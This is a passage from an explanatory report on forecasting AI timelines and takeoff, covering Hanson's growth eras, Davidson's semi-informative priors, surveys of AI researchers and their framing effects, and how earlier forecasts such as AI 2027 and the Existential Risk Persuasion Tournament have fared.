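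AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and every game ended with a clear result. Learning can work the same way wherever a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. Feedback is much slower and less clear when the task is to choose a research direction or run a company.

The analogy is weakest as evidence about takeoff. The 24 hours were the training time of one program, after years of work by DeepMind's researchers. AlphaZero did not design a successor, and its learning algorithm stayed the same. Shulman and Bostrom note that the methods behind chess programs don't transfer easily to other mental tasks. AlphaZero's learning method was more general, but all three games have fixed rules and a board that both players can see.

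### Companies and science

Sceptics sometimes answer that superhuman intelligences already exist. A large company, or science as a whole, can do things that no individual can, and both use their gains to make further progress without causing an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky describes a version of this argument that he attributes, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. In this version, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people invented things and reinvested the proceeds, so there is no reason to expect anything different when the inventors are AIs.

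This is a strong objection to Good's original argument, because it shows that exceeding every individual human and being able to make improvements aren't enough to cause an explosion. Companies spend much of their time coordinating people and waiting for experiments, and the same things might slow thousands of AI researchers.

The weak point in comparing AI to companies is that a company can't copy its best scientist or make its employees' brains faster. When it earns more, it has to hire from a limited population. Until population growth slowed in the 1960s, better technology led to more people, who then improved technology further, but that feedback loop is now mostly broken. Whether today's companies are a good guide to AI depends on how far AI systems can replace researchers.

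### Reference classes and Hanson's growth eras

A forecaster can also compare AI with a group of past cases, called a reference class, and ask how often the predicted event happened in them. This is called taking the outside view because it ignores the details of the new case, and it has improved accuracy in some fields. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to predict, correctly, that the optimism about AI at that time would fade. But Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely justify their choice of cases.

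Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used the great eras of economic growth as a reference class. He fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
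| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next era brings a similar speed-up, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such an era would probably begin within a century, and that AI doing most human work was one way it might happen.

The precision is misleading. Hanson also fitted a simpler model with an extra era between farming and industry, which gave doubling times from under three weeks to four years. When he refitted both models to data from before 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. His preferred model also implies that the world economy would grow by about 5.5 percent a year in 2020, when the industrial part was due to overtake the older one. Actual growth in recent decades has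 been nearer 3 percent.

A different reference class suggests that nothing dramatic will happen. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all changed daily life, but none produced a jump in growth like the one that came with industrialization. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by steady amounts, so its percentage growth slows over time. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the size of those amounts increased only three times, around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

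Suppose someone lists 25 major technologies, including farming and the machinery of the industrial revolution, and finds that only those two transformed growth. The class decides the answer:

| Reference class | Cases | Transformed growth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's eras since hunting | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Major technologies (invented list) | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Technologies that can do most research | 0 | none | no estimate |

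The figure is 100 percent only because Hanson chose eras that transformed growth. His class can help to estimate how fast a new era would be if one came, but not whether AI will bring one. The list of technologies addresses that question, but it treats AI as an ordinary invention. Bartha's conditions suggest looking for whatever connected farming and industry to faster growth, and asking whether AI has it too. If the connection was that more output led to more people with ideas, AI may belong with farming, because it could add to the supply of researchers. A class that shares this feature is more relevant, but it has too few cases for its percentages to mean much.

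### If history had gone differently

Armstrong and colleagues ask whether Moore's law would have survived a slightly different history. Hanson's pattern does worse on this test. Climate might have confined early humans to certain regions and delayed farming. Industry might have started in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal.

*Non-causal models* also considers an earlier arrival. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve, slice and copy into a computer. Human-level machines might then have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s, even if the growth eras had been the same. The dates in Hanson's pattern therefore seem to depend on accidents that the model leaves out.

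Moore's law does better on this test. If Intel had gone bankrupt, another company would probably have taken its place. But *Non-causal models* says that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law, so it may pass partly because we don't know which change would break the pattern. A commenter on the page adds that Moore's law was based on about 25 doublings and Hanson's model on only four eras, which alone might explain the difference.

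Other commenters defend Hanson's pattern. Farming began independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which suggests that something made it likely at about that time. The test also casts more doubt on the predicted dates than on the predicted growth rates. If better crops had let the farming economy double every 500 years rather than every 909, with the other eras unchanged, Hanson's method would predict a doubling time of 0.7 to 4.1 weeks for the next era, which is still extremely fast. When Hanson checked his method against data from before 1900, he also concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

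### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster who doesn't trust any particular pattern can start from the fact that people have tried to build human-level AI and have not yet succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if something has not happened in n trials, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied the rule to AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so there had been 64 years of failure by 2020. The probability of success in the following year was therefore 1/66. The probability of failure over the next 16 years is

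65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this figure is too high. For a project with no history, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is implausible for an ambitious research programme. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 percent.

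Davidson's remedy is to set the chance of success in the first year from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. According to *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of his work, even quick and dramatic technical achievements took more than 50 years on average, and that average excludes failed projects. Davidson favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 300, then 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which gives a 4 percent probability of AGI by 2036.

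Counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years raises the estimate, because both were growing fast, so the period would contain many more trials. Davidson combined these versions, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of about 8 percent for AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent. He chose the weights by intuition, so people with different intuitions would get different numbers.

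Past failure is weak evidence against AGI. Davidson calculates that a probability much below 5 percent would have to come mainly from expecting, before anyone had started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Sceptics who give such a low probability therefore need a reason other than past failure.

Davidson deliberately ignores how close AI systems are to AGI, so his 8 percent is a starting point that a forecaster has to update with other evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, though definitions differ. To get from 8 to 50 percent, a forecaster needs evidence 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as otherwise. The rise in time horizons from two seconds to about a week might be strong enough. Someone who thinks the rise is only twice as likely if AGI arrives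 by 2036 would reach only about 15 percent.

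## What can surveys of experts show?

Another way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive is to ask AI researchers. A well-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. Two years earlier, in October 2023, they had written to 18,459 working email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies (15 percent).

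Two of the milestones in the survey concern machines that can replace people completely:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when machines working without human help can do any task better than people can, and at lower cost.
- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

The instructions for both questions, one about tasks and one about occupations, were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

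### Two dates for nearly the same event

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too. Full automation of labour therefore cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence, though it could come earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. The respondents' date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, so by the rule for nested events their date for full automation of labour should be 2047 or earlier, but they put it at 2116, 69 years later.

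The incompatible answers about tasks and occupations may have come from different researchers. Grace and colleagues put most questions only to random subsets of respondents, and they analysed 1,714 people's answers about tasks but only 774 people's answers about occupations. Still, random groups from the same population should hold much the same opinions, so AI researchers as a body give incompatible answers. About 200 people did contradict themselves by giving a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one, and Grace and colleagues discarded those answers.

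A difference in wording may explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone who expected a world war might reasonably give a later date for occupations. In the reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), the average probability for occupations reaches 20 percent only in 2051. By then the probability for tasks, assuming no disruption, is above 50 percent. If we treat the averages as one person's opinion, the two answers are consistent only if the chance of no disruption before 2051 is at most 40 percent, since 40 percent of 50 is 20. It is hard to believe that AI researchers thought a major disruption to science was that likely.

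The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before respondents estimated when all labour would be automated, they did the same for truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own line of work. They also expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than 2047, although both jobs consist of tasks. People asked about "every task" seem to think of something easier than the hardest jobs it includes.

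Sarma and colleagues offer another excuse, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were instructed to think of feasibility, which rules out this reading of the question, though some may have overlooked the instruction.

### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also split the respondents at random into two halves. They asked one half for the years by which a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, and the other half for its chance of happening within 10, 20, and either 40 or 50 years. For machines better than people at every task, those who named years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away.

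The individual answers show the same effect. By Adamczewski's figures, the typical person asked for a year gave a 50 percent chance of such machines within 20 years, while the typical person asked for the probability within 20 years said 30 percent. Perhaps asking for a year suggests that the event will happen, while asking for a probability makes it easy to answer zero.

Depending on the question and the method, the same survey produces very different dates:

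| Milestone and method | 50 percent point |
|---|---|
| Every task, from people who named a year | 2040 |
| Human level in the respondent's own field, if past progress continues | 2042 |
| Every task, both halves together | 2047 |
| Every task, from people who named a probability | 2057 |
| Tasks and occupations combined by Adamczewski | 2073 |
| Every occupation, both halves together | 2116 |

The date for the respondent's own field is calculated from people's estimates of how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered while they worked in it. It supports the earlier dates, and the true date may be earlier still, because 60 percent of respondents said that progress had sped up. But AI could reach human level in one field, such as speech recognition, long before it could do everything.

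Adamczewski combines the two milestones because reporting them separately lets readers choose the date they prefer. Of the seven articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks. His combined estimate also uses the median of the respondents' probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues use the mean, but he has very low confidence that the median is better. Combining incompatible answers produces one coherent forecast but doesn't show which answer was wrong.

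The average can also hide how people disagree. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, while another gave probabilities near 100 percent, so an average near 50 percent matches almost none of their answers.

### Dates that keep moving

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has published four rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 round, in which researchers already estimated that all occupations would be automated in 122 years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

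| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 | 56 |

The date for tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier in little more than one year. A change in who answered doesn't explain the jump. Grace and colleagues added four venues in 2023, but respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as those from the new venues. ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds, and it was reasonable for respondents to change their minds after that. But for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, dates moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents changed their near-term forecasts slightly and their long-term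 forecasts a great deal, which suggests that the long-term forecasts had little firm basis.

The dates for tasks have moved earlier in every round of the surveys. Coherent forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. A reader might reasonably guess that a survey taken today would produce a date before 2042, though a few revisions can't prove that researchers react too slowly to new evidence.

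The 2024 round changes the findings less than its publication date suggests. The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is narrower, but it has appeared in four rounds, so it isn't an accident of one sample. The answers were also well over 18 months old when they were published. When researchers gave them, the best AI systems had time horizons of less than an hour, compared with about a week in November 2026.

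A newer panel of experts shows how much depends on wording. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average member gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, beats any human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The 23 percent covers all of these events together, and one commenter argues that the summary misreports what the panel members answered, so the figure is weak support for any forecast.

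### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Grace and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways. They first presented an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. The researchers included no objections to the argument, which may have raised the answers.

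They also asked what would happen after machines became better than people at every task. The median probability of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within 30. For AI "vastly better than humans" in all professions, the medians were 10 percent and 60 percent over the same periods. These answers are consistent, since a huge number of machines only slightly better than people might speed up technology enormously.

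A decade earlier, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom had asked 170 people a similar question. Their survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked how soon machines would go from high-level machine intelligence to greatly surpassing every human in most professions. That starting point was easier to reach, since they defined it as a machine able to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date given for reaching it was 2040.

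| Median probability of far superior machines | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

Opinions on takeoff have hardly changed, even though AI changed greatly between 2012 and 2023 and the expected date of human-level machines moved a good deal. Researchers may have learned little about takeoff from that progress, or many of them may have chosen round numbers.

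We can combine the 2023 medians if we treat them as one person's opinion and assume that the speed of takeoff doesn't depend on when it starts. A 50 percent chance of machines better at every task by 2047, followed by a 10 percent chance of vastly better ones within two years, gives at least a 5 percent chance of superintelligence by 2049. The 60 percent chance of vastly better machines within 30 years gives at least 30 percent by 2077. Lifland and colleagues give 35 to 65 percent to something close to superintelligence before 2028. Anyone who cites the survey in support of that forecast has to explain why the typical respondent thought early superintelligence so much less likely, and the survey's age can explain only part of the difference.

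### When experts judge well

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that how well experts perform depends largely on the kind of task. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tend to judge well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists tend to judge poorly. Experts do better when a task repeats, when they soon find out whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts.

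Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have practiced for a long time with prompt feedback. They also warned that people can be skilled at some tasks in their profession but not others, without noticing where their skill ends.

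AI researchers meet these conditions in much of their daily work. Someone who guesses whether a change to a training method will reduce a model's errors may know the answer within days, and may make hundreds of such guesses in a career. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive barely meet them. Superintelligence can arrive only once, nobody has yet had a correct forecast of it confirmed, and the circumstances that produced past progress may not last once AI does the research. Forecasts that AI will do a narrower task by a given date fall in between, because people learn within a few years whether they were right.

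Breaking the problem into parts is the condition forecasters can do most to meet. A growth model does this when it separates the returns to research from the supply of computing power, because other people can then measure each part. In the occupations question, respondents considered particular jobs before giving a date for the automation of all jobs, but they never had to combine their dates for individual jobs. A sceptic could defend 2116 as the more considered answer because respondents thought about particular jobs first, but thinking of the hardest job may simply have made full automation seem further away.

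The large framing effects are what we would expect if the experts had no settled opinion. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts. They mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was worded.

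### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups, and 31 percent replied:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Far superior machines within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 55% |
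| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 50% |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 people in the last group were leading experts, and that the group most willing to reply was already committed to building general AI. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose 1965 forecast had proved right, refused to answer and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then did. That is too few to tell how the majority who never replied differed from those who did.

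Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that expert surveys passed on the beliefs of earlier writers who thought a singularity was inevitable, and made those beliefs look like independent scientific opinion. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejected these writers' arguments and relied on expert surveys for his dates. But Fisher and Severini think the writers had already influenced the people who answered. They note that about 68 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

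Selection bias is a bigger problem for the answers about takeoff than for the dates. Enthusiasts for general AI expected human-level machines by 2040 and the most-cited researchers expected them by 2050, a fairly small difference. But the enthusiasts put the chance of far superior machines within 30 years after that at 90 percent, while the most-cited researchers put it at 50 percent. The overall figure of 75 percent therefore depends heavily on who attended the conferences.

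Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by inviting authors from publication records and telling them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". Of those who responded, 7.6 percent had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would come, so committed believers can't have made up most of the sample. That doesn't fully answer Fisher and Severini, since people who have thought little about a subject may repeat what they have read, and a survey can't separate a researcher's own judgement from opinions common in the field.

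A low response rate can also bias a survey. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey. If the 15 percent who replied gave some outcome an average probability of 50 percent, and the other 85 percent would have given it 30, the true average would be 33 percent. Nobody knows what the other 85 percent would have answered, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias by comparing samples of people who did and didn't reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average, but citation counts made no significant difference to the dates people gave. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than others, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, so this bias would make the published date a little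 too late.

### What a median is evidence of

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, but argue that familiarity with the technology makes them "among the best-positioned" to make educated guesses. That is probably true, and Todd found that AI experts had recently underestimated progress by less than superforecasters did. But the experts' forecasts may still be unreliable, even if they are better than other people's.

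Staff at the leading AI companies are better informed than the typical respondent because they can see systems that the public can't. But they publish less than they used to, and AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented in the 2024 round. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who worked in industry was only 61 percent of the share among people who didn't reply. Company staff also have reasons to expect rapid progress, including a financial stake in it, so their opinions would need the same scrutiny. Researchers have begun to use interviews to ask more detailed questions about automating AI research, but two studies cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covered only eight and five people.

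Averaging thousands of guesses cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. If a question leads people to name dates 17 years too early, asking ten times as many people will produce the same wrong date with a narrower margin of error.

A survey's median answer is good evidence of what published researchers were willing to say in answer to a particular question at the time. That is enough to refute both the claim that only a fringe takes superintelligence seriously and the claim that researchers agreed it was imminent. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

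A survey's median date deserves some weight as evidence of when the event will happen, but not much. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that machines will be better than humans at every task by 2050. If a median like 2047 is twice as likely if such machines will arrive by 2050 as if they won't, that person should raise the estimate to about 46 percent. The factor of two is a guess, but a factor of ten would be hard to defend when a change of wording can move the answer by decades.

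The spread of answers is at least as useful to a planner as the median. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1 percent chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

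## How well have earlier forecasts done?

When experts disagree this widely, readers may want to know which of them have been right before. Finding out requires a way to score forecasts and enough forecasts with known outcomes. For superintelligence, we know the outcomes only of forecasts whose date has passed, such as Good's, so most of the record concerns other things, such as when AI would reach a certain score on a test.

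### Scores and calibration

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities for events ranging from AI test results to human extinction. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

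The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was therefore (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. The relevant property is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 2.3 percent to many different events, about one in 43 of them will happen, and the Olympiad might have been that one.

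Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90 percent on 20 of the days, 18 of which are wet, and 15 percent on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better score of 0.12, and the forecasts help people decide when to take an umbrella.

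Three other questions in the tournament concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). If we treat each as a bet on the result that came about, the scores are:

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
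| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but every event in the table happened, so the comparison favours whoever gave higher probabilities. Someone who gave 90 percent to every claim about AI would have beaten both groups. Faster progress in language models made all four events more likely, so the table mostly shows one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the events were independent.

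A fairer test uses all the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which were 38 of 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The participants also overestimated some technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

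Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Anyone who forecasts a sharp break from a trend, upwards or downwards, therefore needs a good reason.

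### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues found that these dates didn't converge over time and were spread so widely that they looked little better than random guesses. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'.

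More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts and non-experts both showed this tendency. The predictions showed no sign of the supposed tendency to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save the forecaster from death.

A forecaster in 1960 and another in 2010 had very different evidence, so if both said "in about twenty years", they probably didn't base their forecasts on much of it. Perhaps twenty years seems long enough for the unknown discoveries to happen and short enough to be worth writing about. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, researchers in 2016 expected machines to be better than people at every task in 45 years, and those in 2024 expected it in 18. The later figure is also close to twenty years, but the respondents reached it by changing their minds as AI improved.

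The database could only reveal forecasts that were too early, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. A forecast made in 1970 that it would arrive in 2100 may turn out to be 70 years too late, but that error would not show up in 2012. The database is therefore good evidence that the forecasters' dates were unreliable, but weak evidence that they were generally too early.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

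In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. Some of the organisers had designed computers, so they knew from experience what computers could do. The organisers had also broken the problem into parts, which usually helps experts judge well.

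Almost sixty years later, Armstrong and colleagues judged that nobody had yet accomplished any of the tasks. Read literally, the proposal promised only progress on one or more of them, which is hard to refute. The organisers' mistake was to think the tasks were much easier than they are. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. But the organisers could have recognised that their early successes might have been on the easier problems.

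Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, and his 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and AI*, ridiculed the field. Yet he was right that its optimism would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's paper by every reasonable measure.

Famous outsiders do not show that outsiders forecast better than experts. They are a biased sample, because outsiders whose criticisms fail are seldom remembered. Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which language models now do routinely. He was wrong about the limits of AI even though he had been right about its next few decades.

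The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many dated predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess them and found that the predictions were surprisingly good but that Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. They think this casts some doubt on his later predictions. It is also a reason to have someone other than the forecaster grade predictions.

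### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. By 2025, people had solved one. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked its new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the other six. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP as a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month.

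In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated between 18 August and 15 September how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The median estimate for 2040 was 60 percent. A quarter of the experts said 30 percent or less, and a quarter said 81 percent or more (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came with a computer-checked proof. If LEAP counts it, someone who gave 30 percent on the 2040 question scores 0.49, the median expert 0.16, and someone who gave 81 percent 0.04, where lower is better. These scores make the forecasts look better than they were, because the 2040 question doesn't measure errors in timing. An expert who spread 81 percent evenly over the years to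 2040 would have given the first year less than six percentage points. Todd, who was on the panel, gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027, and would score 0.86 on that forecast.

The wording "substantially assist" would cover the event even if mathematicians had supplied much of the idea. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, is stricter. It requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The September solution can satisfy this question only once a journal publishes it, so the same event could count as a success under the first wording years before it does under the second.

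LEAP is itself an example of how wording can distort a record. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on a different question, about rapid AI progress, after titotal explained an error. The question had involved predicting other people's answers rather than giving one's own probability.

Other forecasts of AI in mathematics did worse. According to Todd, the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but we would need to see the rest of his predictions to know how much.

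Armstrong and colleagues had suggested why such events are hard to date. They distinguished "grind", where steady work will eventually reach the goal, from "insight", where somebody needs an unexpected idea, and they treated hard mathematical conjectures as examples of insight. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas than there turned out to be. AI solved open problems soon after it got better at those with known answers, so companies seem able to get at least some mathematical insight by grind. It is still uncertain whether the same is true of the ideas that AI research needs.

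### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many dated numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the numbers for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a pace. If the scenario allowed eight months for some development and it took twelve, the pace is two-thirds. Some of the results were:

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
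|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | the model's central curve | 1.04 times its pace |

In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, though they think that is a worse measure. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 70 to 90 percent. The result for the time horizon depends on which curve is used. It was on schedule by the model's central curve, but the graph they had published with the scenario contained an error, and against the curve in that graph, the pace was only 66 percent.

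The forecasters graded themselves, an approach that didn't work well for Kurzweil. But they published their calculations and graded several of their predictions as too fast. They judged that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it had been at the start. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure should not carry much weight in the grade, because it went from behind to ahead so quickly, and partly because estimates of the past changed.

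The larger limitation is that the predictions for 2025 cover only the period before takeoff. In the scenario, takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but this assumes that the pace measured before takeoff would hold during it.

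*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, Aschenbrenner was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The scorecard marks AGI by 2027 as open, and the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

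### Eighteen months of underestimates

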